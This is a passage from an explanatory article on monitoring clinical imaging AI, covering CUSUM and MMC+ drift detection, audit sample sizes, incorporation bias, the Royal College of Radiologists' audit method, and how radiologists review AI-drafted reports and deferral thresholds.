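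Here the upgrade hardly affected the human reader, so the gap between human and AI widened, which suggested the problem was in the AI. This won't always happen. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined 11 AI models and seven properties of how mammograms are taken, including the machine version. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that these properties affected radiologists as well as the AI. If both get worse together, their rate of disagreement may not change much.

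### Cumulative sums for small, lasting changes

A control chart judges each day separately, so it is slow to detect a small change that persists. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up the daily deviations. To detect an increase, the software works through these steps:

1. Start the running total $S$ at zero.
2. Each day, take the new value $x_i$, subtract the usual mean $\mu_0$ and a small allowance $k$, and add the result to the total.
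3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold $h$.

As a formula,

$$S_i^{+} = \max\big(0,\; S_{i-1}^{+} + x_i - \mu_0 - k\big)$$

A second total does the same for decreases:

$$S_i^{-} = \max\big(0,\; S_{i-1}^{-} - x_i + \mu_0 - k\big)$$

Zamzmi and colleagues give $k = \sigma/2$ and $h = 4\sigma$ as common choices, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the charted value. The allowance, $k$, stops ordinary variation from building up. The example below has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so $k$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 4. On day 3, the true mean rises to about 1.5.

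| Day | Value | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 4.2 (alarm) |

No single value comes near the control chart's limit of 3. A control chart would take about 15 days on average to detect a change of this size, compared with about five for CUSUM. CUSUM also raises more false alarms, about one every 168 days with these settings if the software tracks both increases and decreases. A hospital can make them rarer by raising $h$ or $k$, but CUSUM then takes longer to detect a real change.

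To compare the charts, the FDA researchers simulated 60 days with 100 images a day. In the CT test, 0 to 1% of the images had the wrong orientation in the first month and 3 to 5% in the second. CUSUM detected the change after two to four days, depending on $k$, with no false alarms. The control chart raised one alarm, on day 37, and then went back to normal. On chest X-rays mixed with other kinds of image, CUSUM took one or two days to detect the change, while the control chart came close to its limits without crossing them. A supplementary rule, such as an alarm after seven days in a row on the same side of the mean, might have caught the change.

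The comparison may be unfair to the control chart. The paper describes the chart's limits as calculated from the mean and standard deviation of individual images. If the researchers used those limits unchanged for daily averages of 100 images, the limits were ten times too wide.

Children's X-rays were harder to detect among adults' X-rays. CUSUM detected the change quickly but raised several false alarms beforehand, perhaps because older teenagers' X-rays resemble adults'. The journal version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, reports a sensitivity of 85.4% for individual children's X-rays, compared with 89.4% in the preprint.

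These simulations are a fairly easy test. The changes were sudden, and most of the foreign images were so different that a filter could have rejected them one by one. Real drift is often slower and affects many scans slightly.

### Why a fall in sensitivity takes so long to detect

Sensitivity depends only on diseased patients, who may be a small fraction of those scanned. Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the fall. For a one-sided test, it needs about

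$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} + 0.842\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2}}{0.9 - 0.8}\right)^2 \approx 69$$

diseased patients, or roughly 70. At 1% prevalence, that means about 7,000 exams. A service with 200 exams a day would need 35 days to perform them, and it would then have to find out which women had cancer. The same service would see the jump in recall rate on the first day.

Smaller services need far longer to collect enough cases. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) reports 78 cancers among the women whom human readers recalled during eight months of screening in South Birmingham, which is barely enough for one such test. At 5% prevalence, Moscow's monthly sample of 80 scans would take about a year and a half to yield 70 bleeds.

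The hospital can speed this up by choosing cases instead of sampling at random. It can pull the last 70 scans on which a radiologist reported a bleed and count how many the AI flagged. This leaves out bleeds that the radiologist missed, so it measures the AI's sensitivity for reported bleeds only. It is still a good way to detect a fall in sensitivity, provided the radiologists' performance stays about the same.

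### CheXstray and MMC+

Because accuracy takes so long to measure, researchers have tried to infer problems from data that arrive the same day. CheXstray, a system for chest X-rays, combined each scan's metadata, the appearance of the images and the AI's outputs into a single score. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues, 2024), written by CheXstray's developers, reports that this score tracked accuracy closely when they created drift artificially, but real data were more complicated.

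Their successor system, MMC+, works as follows:

1. The hospital chooses a reference period during which it knows how accurate the AI is.
2. Every day, the software compares the last 30 days of scans with the reference period. It measures the distance between the two for each metadata field, for the image features and for the AI's outputs. The image features come from an existing model for medical images, so the hospital doesn't have to train one.
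3. It expresses each distance relative to the variation within the reference period, then combines them.
4. It raises an alarm if the combined score reaches 10.

In symbols, if $d_c$ is the distance for component $c$, $m_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of that distance within the reference period, and $w_c$ is the component's weight,

$$\text{MMC+} = \sum_c w_c\,\frac{d_c - m_c}{s_c}$$

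The metadata, image features and outputs each get a third of the weight. The software doesn't need any new diagnoses once the hospital has set it up.

The threshold comes from Cantelli's inequality. Whatever the shape of a distribution, the probability of a value at least $T$ standard deviations above the mean is at most $1/(1+T^2)$. Setting this bound to 1% gives $T = \sqrt{99} \approx 9.95$. The method is cautious, but it relies on knowing the usual variation. The reference period, October to December 2019, contains only three separate 30-day windows, all from the same time of year.

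Merkow and colleagues tested MMC+ on 90,581 chest X-ray studies from Massachusetts General Hospital, using a network that detects nine findings. The MMC+ score was steady until March 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic reached Massachusetts. It then rose sharply and stayed high until the data ended in mid-2021. Their counts imply that the alarm came 27 days after the state declared an emergency on 10 March. The 30-day window causes much of this delay because it still contains many older scans.

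The table shows how often the network's AUROC stayed within its usual range, which the researchers set at three standard deviations either side of the reference average.

| Finding | MMC+ below 10 | MMC+ 10 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 91% | 39% |
| Pneumonia | 91% | 51% |
| Fluid in the lungs (oedema) | 85% | 81% |
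| Fluid around the lungs | 100% | 89% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 100% | 100% |

Performance that leaves its usual range hasn't necessarily got worse. After the alarm, the network became less accurate at recognising an enlarged heart but better at recognising lung opacity. Its performance on pneumothorax stayed within the usual range, partly because that range was so wide.

The researchers call a high score a "sensitive but not specific" indicator of changed performance. This slightly overstates its sensitivity, since accuracy for an enlarged heart was outside its usual range 29% of the time when the score was below 10. The study covers only one large event at one hospital. Its 713 windows amount to about two years of independent monthly readings, because neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days.

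The metadata helped most in finding a cause. Hospitals can take a frontal chest X-ray from behind the patient or, often when the patient can't stand, from the front. The heart looks larger when the X-ray is taken from the front. The share of X-rays taken that way rose from under 20% to over 40% around June 2020, just as the network got worse at detecting an enlarged heart. A radiology department could act on that information, for example by warning clinicians about the AI's heart findings on those X-rays.

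Merkow and colleagues also showed that the score returns to normal if the hospital chooses a newer reference period. This resets only the monitor, though they describe it as restoring the model's stability. The model's accuracy for an enlarged heart was still low, so a hospital that reset the reference without first measuring accuracy would have turned off a justified alarm.

### Whether a change in the scans predicts lost accuracy

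*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied the same pandemic with 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto. Software that combined image features with the AI's outputs detected the first wave after a delay. The alarm reflected a real change in the patients, but the AI's accuracy, measured by average AUROC over its 14 findings, barely changed.

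An average can hide changes in accuracy on individual findings, though. When the researchers altered the mix of patients from different hospital sites, overall accuracy measures changed by less than 3%, but results for individual findings changed more. In Boston, too, results improved for some findings and worsened for others. A hospital should therefore track each important finding separately, even though drift takes longer to detect with fewer diseased patients in each group.

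The size of the alarm is also a poor guide to the size of the change. Kore and colleagues' software detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients aged 65 or over had to increase by 30% before it raised an alarm. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. Detection also depended on sample size. With 4,000 images, the software detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected no increase at all. A department that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would need 40 days to collect 4,000.

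In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) tested ways to detect drift, using 130,486 retinal photographs and an AI that detects diabetic eye disease. Their best method trains a second network to tell current images from older ones. If the network beats chance on images it hasn't seen, the two groups must differ. With 500 images for training and 500 for testing, the method always detected a change in image quality or in the share of patients who also had other eye diseases. It needed 30,000 training images to detect a change in the balance of men and women 79% of the time.

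The study didn't test whether these alarms predict lost accuracy, but its accuracy figures for each group suggest that they often wouldn't. The AI's sensitivity was 66% for both men and women, so a shift in the mix of men and women, which was the hardest change to detect, would have done little harm. Sensitivity was 82% in patients with other eye diseases and 58% in the rest. If more patients with other eye diseases arrived, the software would quickly raise an alarm, even though the AI would catch a larger share of the target disease, with slightly lower specificity.

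The 2026 study of prediction sets during the pandemic likewise found that a detectable change doesn't always mean lost reliability. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a paper on chest X-rays, treats whether a change is detectable, whether it affects the task, and whether it does harm as separate questions, and discusses what a hospital should do when different monitors disagree. If the image features change but the outputs don't, for instance, the cause may be a harmless change such as a new scanner. If the outputs change but the images don't, the first thing to check is whether the vendor has updated the AI.

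Kore and colleagues recommend using input drift as a prompt to measure accuracy when diagnoses are slow or expensive to collect. The evidence supports this use, but not monitoring drift instead of accuracy. A hospital also needs some audits on a fixed schedule, because the AI can get worse at one finding while the inputs look normal.

### When radiology reports supply the right answers

An audit needs the true diagnosis for each scan, and paying radiologists to reread thousands of scans is expensive. Hospitals already have a report for nearly every scan, so researchers increasingly use a language model to extract the findings from these reports. Merkow and colleagues gave Qwen 1.5-72B a few examples and had it do this for their X-ray reports. They dropped five categories that the model extracted inconsistently, including fractures and lung lesions, which a hospital would probably want to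 monitor.

Small extraction errors can greatly distort an audit's results when a disease is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a pneumothorax, and the language model finds all 10 in the reports but also misreads 1% of the other reports as positive. It then labels about 20 patients as having a pneumothorax, half of them incorrectly. If the radiology AI flags 9 of the 10 real cases and few other patients, its measured sensitivity will be under 50% instead of 90%.

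If this error stayed constant, the hospital could still compare one month with the next, but the error may itself drift. If radiologists switch to a new report template that the language model reads badly, the AI will appear to get worse even though it has not changed. Kore and colleagues warn that changes in the patients can affect automatic labels in the same way. The hospital can guard against this by having a person check a small sample of the labels in every audit, especially after a change in how radiologists write.

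A more basic problem arises if the radiologist saw the AI's result before writing the report. The report is then partly a copy of the answer it is supposed to check, which statisticians call incorporation bias. Suppose there are 100 bleeds and the AI flags 80. Working alone, a radiologist would find 18 of the other 20. With the AI's "no bleed" on the screen, the radiologist finds only 10. An audit that trusts the reports gives these results:

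| | Bleeds in the reports | AI's apparent sensitivity | AI's true sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist hasn't seen the AI's result | 98 | 82% | 80% |
| Radiologist has seen the AI's result | 90 | 89% | 80% |

The table assumes that the radiologist confirms all 80 bleeds that the AI flags. The AI looks better in the second row because the radiologist has become worse at correcting it. If radiologists always followed the AI, the audit would find no disagreement and a sensitivity of 100%, however bad the AI was. The same bias can make false alarms look correct if radiologists copy them into their reports.

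The best protection is a reference standard that doesn't depend on the report, such as pathology, an operation or a later scan. If none is available, a second radiologist can reread a random sample without seeing either the AI's result or the first report. The sample has to include scans that both the AI and the first radiologist called normal, because auditing only their disagreements would miss the errors they share.

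### The Royal College of Radiologists' method

Many hospitals rely on informal user reports, which can reveal a sudden, large increase in false alarms. But nobody is likely to notice a few extra missed findings a month. In March 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists published a monitoring method that hospitals can follow without specialised software.

The first step is an inventory of the department's AI products. UK regulations already require one for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, and the RCR suggests including other imaging AI too. The inventory records the company, the product, the current software version, the year the hospital first installed the product and the year it installed the current version. An investigator who sees a jump in a chart needs this information to check whether an update happened at the same time.

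The second step is to decide what to monitor, under three headings:

- **People:** are all users working with the AI as intended?
- **Process:** does the AI receive every relevant scan and return results promptly?
- **Product:** does the AI detect findings accurately?

The hospital then collects data, names a person responsible for the work, and agrees in advance what will happen if results get worse. Possible responses include taking a larger sample, monitoring more closely, and suspending the AI during a review. The RCR suggests that hospitals watch quick indicators between full audits, such as the share of scans flagged.

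The RCR illustrates its accuracy audit with an AI that detects pneumothorax on chest X-rays. The hospital begins in shadow mode, running the AI on real scans while hiding its results from clinicians. This avoids incorporation bias, because the radiologists write their reports without the AI's help. Staff compare each report with the AI's result, and an expert looks at the X-rays where the two disagree.

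The hospital can also estimate how much the AI might help. The enhanced detection rate is

$$\text{EDR} = \frac{\text{confirmed cases that the AI flagged and the report missed}}{\text{all confirmed cases}}$$

Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax. The AI and the radiologist both find 80, the radiologist alone finds 10, the AI alone finds 5, and both miss the other 5. The audit confirms 95 cases, so the EDR is 5/95, or about 5%. The AI's measured sensitivity is 85/95, or 89%, although its true sensitivity is 85%. The audit counts the 5 cases that both missed as correct negatives because nobody had a reason to look at them again.

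The EDR is the most that the AI could add to detection if radiologists' own performance didn't change. Once radiologists can see the AI's flags, they may dismiss some correct ones and overlook findings that the AI missed. The RCR therefore recommends repeating the audit after the AI goes live. The repeat also checks emergency doctors' notes written before the radiology report was available, since those doctors may act on the AI's result first.

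Shadow mode has already been useful in breast screening. In South Birmingham, Smith and colleagues ran Mia silently beside the usual two readers for eight months and reviewed the cases on which Mia and the readers disagreed. The live trial of Google's system at 12 British sites also left patients' care unchanged, and it showed that the system needed a new threshold. The disadvantage of shadow mode is that if the AI finds disease that radiologists miss, patients don't benefit during the shadow period unless somebody reviews the disagreements promptly.

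As an example of drift, the RCR describes disagreement on pneumothorax cases rising from 3% to 8% between two audits, which might lead to a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. With 100 cases in each audit, such a rise could quite easily be chance. A hospital would need about 250 cases in each audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size with a one-sided 5% test. The RCR leaves sample sizes to be decided locally. A small hospital may have to combine its data with data from others that use the same product, and the RCR's registry can help it find them.

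After an AI update, running the old and new versions on the same scans is a much more efficient test. The patients and scanners are identical, so any difference in the results must come from the software. The RCR describes a hospital that did this after an update to its software for measuring lung nodules. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the recommended follow-up. The comparison doesn't show which version was right, so a radiologist still has to read some of the scans on which they differ.

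## How clinicians review and approve AI results

Control charts and audits come too late for a patient whose scan is waiting to be read. That patient depends on the clinician who reviews the scan. How closely the clinician examines the AI's answer depends largely on when the answer appears. The table describes five common arrangements, though products differ in the details, particularly in what they save.

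| Arrangement | What the clinician sees, and when | What counts as approval | What the record can contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reorders the worklist | A flag, or no flag, before opening the scan | Signing a report written without AI findings | The flag, the report and the time of each |
| AI appears after the clinician's own reading | The scan alone, then the AI's result | Confirming or changing the first reading | The first reading, the AI's result and the final reading |
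| AI appears during the reading | The AI's marks, or their absence, beside the scan from the start | Signing the report | The AI's result and the report, but not what the clinician would have concluded alone |
| AI is one of two independent readers | The scan alone, and the AI's result only if the two disagree | Agreement between the readers, or an arbitrator's decision | Two separate results and any arbitration |
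| AI drafts the report | A complete text, ready to edit | Signing the text, edited or not | The draft, the signed report and the time between them |

### One missed bleed under five arrangements

Suppose a patient has fallen and has a thin layer of blood against the skull, but the AI finds no bleed.

If the AI only reorders the worklist, a scan with bleeding that it failed to flag may wait longer, but the radiologist still reads it much as they would without AI and may well find the bleeding. They haven't reviewed the AI's result, though, and may not know it was wrong. A false alarm is much easier to notice, because the radiologist opens a flagged scan and finds no bleeding.

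In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore reported the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice, first in order of arrival and later in an order set by AI. In the AI's order, the median time from the start of the session to a finished report was 19 minutes for critical X-rays and 64 minutes for normal ones. In order of arrival, this time did not differ significantly by urgency. But the AI assigned the urgency categories, so a collapsed lung that it classed as normal would have waited with the normal X-rays.

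SimonMed (2026), an American imaging company, reports that after it introduced AI reordering in routine use, turnaround for X-rays showing a fracture fell by 83.8%, from about two days to under eight hours. Turnaround also improved for X-rays without a fracture, so other changes probably contributed. As with the earlier results, the announcement gives no separate figure for fractures that the AI missed.

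In the second arrangement, the radiologist reads the head CT before seeing the AI's result. If they have already reported the blood, the AI's "no bleed" result conflicts with their report, and they must decide whether to keep their finding. If they also missed the blood, the two results match and nothing prompts another look. This arrangement is slower because the radiologist has to do a full reading first, but a hospital that saves that reading can count how often the AI changed a radiologist's mind and, once the diagnosis is known, check whether each change was right.

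When the AI's marks are on the screen from the start, the radiologist can easily check a false mark because it shows where to look. A wrong measurement is harder to notice because the number may look plausible. Elnaeem (2026), in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, advises ultrasound staff to check that the software has measured between the correct points before they accept the measurement.

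When the AI misses blood on a scan, it leaves the blood unmarked, which can make the scan look reassuring. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* summarises a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays. With AI, average reading time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds when the AI found nothing, and hardly changed when there were findings. Most of the time saved was probably on healthy patients, but the scans the AI calls negative also include those with findings it missed, so clinicians spend less time on these too.

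The fourth arrangement, in which AI replaces the second reader, is used mainly in breast screening. If a hospital used it for head CT and the radiologist reported a bleed that the AI had missed, the case would go to an arbitrator, who could still side with the AI. If both missed the bleed, the case would close without arbitration, and only one person would have looked at the scan instead of the two required in ordinary double reading.

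In the last arrangement, the radiologist opens a draft report in which "No intracranial haemorrhage" is one of perhaps a dozen sentences reporting normal findings. They have to find the bleed the AI missed, recognise that the sentence is wrong and replace it. If they don't, they sign an official report that contains the AI's error.

The radiologist signs a report in all five cases. If they also overlook the blood, none of the arrangements reveals that the AI missed it, and their signature looks the same as if they had checked every AI result against the images.

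### How a model produces a draft

As Hartsock and colleagues describe, a typical drafting model has an image encoder, which turns the scan into features, and a language model, which uses the features to write text. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, put such a model into live use at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system in Illinois. It drafts reports for X-rays of any part of the body:

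1. The software arranges the new X-rays on the right half of a square image and one earlier exam on the left.
2. The encoder divides the square into small patches and converts them into features.
3. The language model receives the features and a short text that contains the type of exam, the reason for it, the type and timing of the earlier exam, and the name of the radiologist who will read it.
4. The language model writes the report one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

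At each step $t$, the model estimates the probability of every possible next token $w_t$, given the tokens so far and the inputs:

$$P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\ \text{images},\ \text{exam details})$$

After writing "No acute intracranial", a similar model for head CT would almost certainly write "haemorrhage" next, whatever the scan shows. If the scan does show a haemorrhage, the model made its mistake when it wrote "No". Normal sentences are very common in past reports, so faint evidence of blood may not be enough to make the model depart from them. The finished sentence reads the same whether the model was nearly certain or almost undecided.

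Northwestern's drafts contain a similar pattern. In shadow mode, the researchers used the drafts to flag unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. The system flagged 24 of the 33 such cases among 97,651 X-rays. In eight of the nine it missed, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft reported no significant pneumothorax.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, confident text could make clinicians more likely to accept a wrong answer, but it found no study that had tested this directly.

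Some tools give the radiologist more than a block of text to check. The Singapore tool shows each AI finding as a tag with a probability and a heat map of its location on the X-ray. The radiologist accepts or rejects each tag, and the software puts the accepted findings into a report. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026) proposes going further by showing the source of each drafted sentence, flagging unsupported claims and drafting the conclusion only from findings supported by evidence. The design has no test results yet.

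Tags and source labels help mainly with findings the AI reported. A bleed the AI missed would have no tag for the radiologist to reject. A per-finding check would cover it only if the software required the radiologist to confirm important negatives, such as "no haemorrhage", and even then the radiologist could confirm them without checking the scan.

### Editing and signing the draft

At Northwestern, a draft report was ready a median of three seconds after the software began processing the X-ray. It appeared as a template in the radiologists' usual reporting software. Radiologists could select the template, check the text against the images, edit it and sign. The system logged the draft, whether the radiologist used it, the final report and the time taken.

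The researchers compared drafts with signed reports by counting the words that radiologists added, removed or replaced, then dividing by the length of the draft. The median ratio was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. For a 40-word chest draft, a ratio of 0.31 is about 12 word changes.

The percentage of words changed in an AI draft measures how much radiologists rewrote, not how many errors they corrected. Changing "No intracranial haemorrhage" to "Small subdural haemorrhage" replaces two words, or 5% of a 40-word draft, and could save the patient's life. A radiologist who prefers different phrasing can change half the draft without altering its meaning. An unedited draft doesn't show whether the radiologist checked every sentence or none.

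In the Singapore study, Sridharan and colleagues counted findings instead of words. Radiologists removed at least one of the AI's findings in 46.7% of cases and added a finding that it hadn't flagged in 3.1%. The researchers take this as indirect evidence that the radiologists stayed vigilant. The removals do show that the radiologists weren't accepting everything, but the low rate of additions could mean either that the AI missed little or that radiologists rarely noticed what it missed. The researchers had an unaided report on every X-ray from the first session, so they could have checked which findings were missing from the second session's reports, but they did not assess accuracy or discrepancies between reports.

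AI drafting of radiology reports has expanded beyond small trials. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* (2026) states that the company's investigational models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams by 22 October, averaging more than 37,000 a day. Radiologists review, edit and sign these drafts under a research protocol.

### How much time drafts save

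Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-ray readings that used a draft with the same number of earlier readings by the same radiologists. Average documentation time was 29 seconds shorter with the drafts. A control group who didn't use the drafts showed no clear change over the same period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the difference, although radiologists weren't randomly assigned to the groups.

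In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two junior radiologists each reported the chest X-rays of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, one starting from an AI draft and the other without one. A senior radiologist then revised and finalised the reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a small pilot with simulated drafts for chest CT. The table compares the times in these studies with those from Singapore, from *Enhancing radiology workflows* (a proof-of-concept test of chest X-ray drafts) and from *NV-Reason-CT* (a 2026 study of CT drafts).

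| Study | Scans | Without a draft | With a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | X-rays, live use | 189 s | 160 s |
| Bai and colleagues | Chest X-rays, live use | 148 s | 121 s |
| Sridharan and colleagues | Chest X-rays, read twice | 2 min (median) | 32 s (median) |
| *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* | Chest X-rays, three radiologists | 114 s | 105 s (not significant) |
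| Acosta and colleagues | Chest CT, three readers | 573 s (median) | 435 s (median) |
| *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) | CT, times reported by the readers | 26 min | 13 min |

The two live studies that compared drafted and undrafted reports found similar time savings, 16% and 18%. The 73% saving in Singapore is much less certain. The radiologists read the same X-rays twice, always without AI first, and had to use the tool in the second session. Different systems timed the two sessions, and the first system seems to have recorded only whole minutes. The worklist order also changed along with the reporting tool.

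Northwestern's CT follow-up included 52,230 exams, 41% of them of the brain. According to *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (Carey, 2025), AI drafts saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per report, or nearly a quarter of reporting time. This result comes from a conference abstract.

The effect of drafts on speed varies a lot between radiologists. In the proof-of-concept test, one radiologist was 27% faster with drafts, while another was 9% slower, though that slowdown could be chance. Fixing a draft that needs many corrections can take longer than filling in a familiar template.

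### Errors that drafts keep or introduce

Northwestern found no sign that AI drafts made reports worse. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the 11,980 reports that used drafts and 16 of the 11,980 that didn't. In a separate check, other radiologists rated 800 reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy or in the types of error.

Neither check could rule out a small but important harm. If drafts caused one extra serious miss per 200 reports, that would affect about 60 patients among the 11,980, but the 400 reports with drafts that reviewers saw would contain only about two of those misses. Two would be very hard to detect, because the reviewers gave unanimous accuracy scores to only 61% of the reports. Corrections are an even weaker measure, because somebody has to discover an error before correcting it. With counts as low as 16 and 17, the true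 correction rate could also have halved or doubled.

In a large chest X-ray study, reviewers rated unedited AI drafts nearly as highly as radiologists' reports. They accepted the drafts in 70.5% of ratings and the radiologists' reports in 73.3%, according to *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a 2026 review. They identified missed findings in 18.5% of ratings of the drafts and 17.8% of ratings of the radiologists' reports, so clinicians signing the drafts would still have many omissions to catch.

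To test whether clinicians catch errors in draft reports, researchers need to know which drafts are wrong. Acosta and colleagues therefore planted one to three errors in half of their drafts. Final reports contained about 8 clinically significant errors in 30 readings with a draft and 11 in 29 readings with a normal template, a difference that could easily be chance. The study had only 20 scans and three readers, two of them trainees, and it didn't report how many of the planted errors remained in the final reports. Several of the researchers work for a2z Radiology AI, which sells drafting software, and one of them co-founded it.

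The pilot's display also shows why omissions are hard to catch. It highlighted any text that described an abnormality, real or not, so false findings stood out while planted omissions looked like the rest of the normal text. Highlighting helps radiologists review what the AI found, but it could make them less likely to question the rest.

Drafts can also improve reports. In the Chinese trial, experts rated junior radiologists' reports, before the senior radiologist revised them, about a quarter of a point higher when the juniors had started from a draft. Ratings also varied less, which may mean fewer bad reports. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study* describes a study in which five radiologists read 758 chest X-rays. Drafts raised their sensitivity for some findings, including a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest), for which it rose from 84.3% to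 90.8%. The study's corresponding author disclosed working for the model's developer.

The largest claims come from a company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies. Its *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* (2026) reports that the company's models improved detection on CT by an average of 40.9%, and by as much as 109.6% for one condition. Mosaic calls these gains the enhanced detection rate, but the Royal College of Radiologists' measure of that name can't exceed 100%. If Mosaic divided by the cases in the original reports instead of all confirmed cases, its 40.9% average would be about 29% under the College's definition.

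That would still be a large gain. However, Mosaic compared AI drafts with old reports that radiologists wrote without AI, so the result doesn't show what radiologists do with the drafts. They might reject some of the correct extra findings, or miss a bleed because the draft omitted it.

### What makes approval more than a formality

A radiologist can only correct the missed bleed if they have time to look for it. Studies measure time per case well, but they usually treat a shorter time as a benefit. In Singapore, the median reading time for X-rays that the AI classed as normal was 12 seconds, and a quarter took 8 seconds or less. Readers in the study of 18,680 X-rays were similarly fast without AI, averaging 13 seconds on AI-negative images. Researchers would have to measure missed findings at different reading times to tell whether 12 seconds is too short.

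The radiologist also needs the full images and any earlier exams. Northwestern's model uses only one earlier exam, so a radiologist who opens an older one may see that a finding described as stable has been growing slowly. Huang and colleagues didn't report how often radiologists opened earlier exams before signing. Even with the images open, a radiologist may spend more time looking at the text. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) cites a concern that structured templates draw attention from the diagnosis to the reporting system. Eye tracking could test whether a radiologist looked at the part of the scan where the blood was, which a signature can't show.

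Authority to override the AI depends partly on who signs the report. Elnaeem notes that trained sonographers in the United Kingdom can issue their own ultrasound reports, whereas in the United States a physician signs. In the Chinese trial, a junior radiologist could change the draft, but a senior one made the final decision. The edits at Northwestern and the rejected findings in Singapore show that radiologists do use their authority, but not how often they were right to, since rejecting a real finding counts the same as rejecting a false one.

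Those overrides would be more informative if radiologists recorded a reason for each one. Northwestern's log can show that a radiologist replaced "no" with "small", but not whether they were correcting a miss or adding information from another exam. With a short menu of reasons, such as "missed finding", "false finding" and "wording only", a hospital could count the AI's errors without rereading every report. The menu would add work to each edit, and it wouldn't capture errors that the radiologist didn't notice. Elnaeem recommends documenting when and how AI contributed to an exam, but none of the drafting studies tested whether recording a reason improves accuracy.

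Feedback on outcomes is the least studied of these conditions. If the patient with the head injury returns a week later with a larger bleed, the hospital can compare the first scan, the draft and the signed report, and tell the radiologist what happened. Without that feedback, a radiologist who accepts a wrong draft may never learn that it was wrong, and each report they sign without hearing of a problem may increase their trust in the next draft. Huang and colleagues used later corrections and peer review to evaluate the reports, but didn't test whether sharing the results with radiologists made them better at finding errors in drafts.

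## Deciding which scans a clinician must read

If a radiologist spends only 12 seconds on an X-ray that the AI calls normal, a hospital may ask whether anyone needs to read it. Deferral is a rule for making that choice for each scan. The AI decides the scans it is likely to get right and passes the others to a clinician.

### When a reading is worth its cost

The software should pass a scan to a clinician if

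$$\text{expected cost of an AI error} > \text{expected cost of a clinician's error} + \text{cost of reading}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that reading a mammogram costs 1 unit, recalling a healthy woman costs 20 and missing a cancer costs 2,000. A radiologist finds 70% of cancers and recalls 4% of healthy women. Let $p$ be the probability of cancer given the AI's score. If the AI calls the exam normal and nobody reads it, the expected cost is $2{,}000p$. If a radiologist reads it, the expected cost is

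$$0.3 \times 2{,}000p + 0.04 \times 20(1-p) + 1$$

The two are equal when $p$ is about 1.3 in 1,000, so the AI should clear exams below that level. The same calculation for exams that the AI would recall gives an upper threshold of about 29 in 1,000, above which the AI should recall the woman without asking a radiologist. Radiologists read the exams in between.

These thresholds depend on how accurately radiologists read exams with the same score, which may differ from their overall accuracy. Cancers that get low scores from the AI may also be hard for people to see. If radiologists find only 40% of those cancers, a reading is less likely to find a cancer, so the lower threshold rises to about 2.2 in 1,000.

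The AI's error rate is also hard to estimate when cancer is rare. If a hospital finds six cancers among 5,000 low-scoring exams, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 2.6 per 1,000, a range that includes both versions of the threshold. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing a target workload instead of an error rate. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, lists a study that set its cut-off in advance to exclude about half of all exams. This determines how much reading the AI saves but doesn't limit how many cancers it misses.

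### Decision referral in mammography

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a rule with two thresholds, which they call decision referral. The AI gives each exam a score from 0 to 1, and what happens next depends on the score:

- **Below the lower threshold:** the software prepares a normal report.
- **Between the thresholds:** a radiologist reads the exam without seeing the AI's result.
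- **Above the upper threshold:** a radiologist reads the exam, and a "safety net" warning appears if they are about to call it normal.

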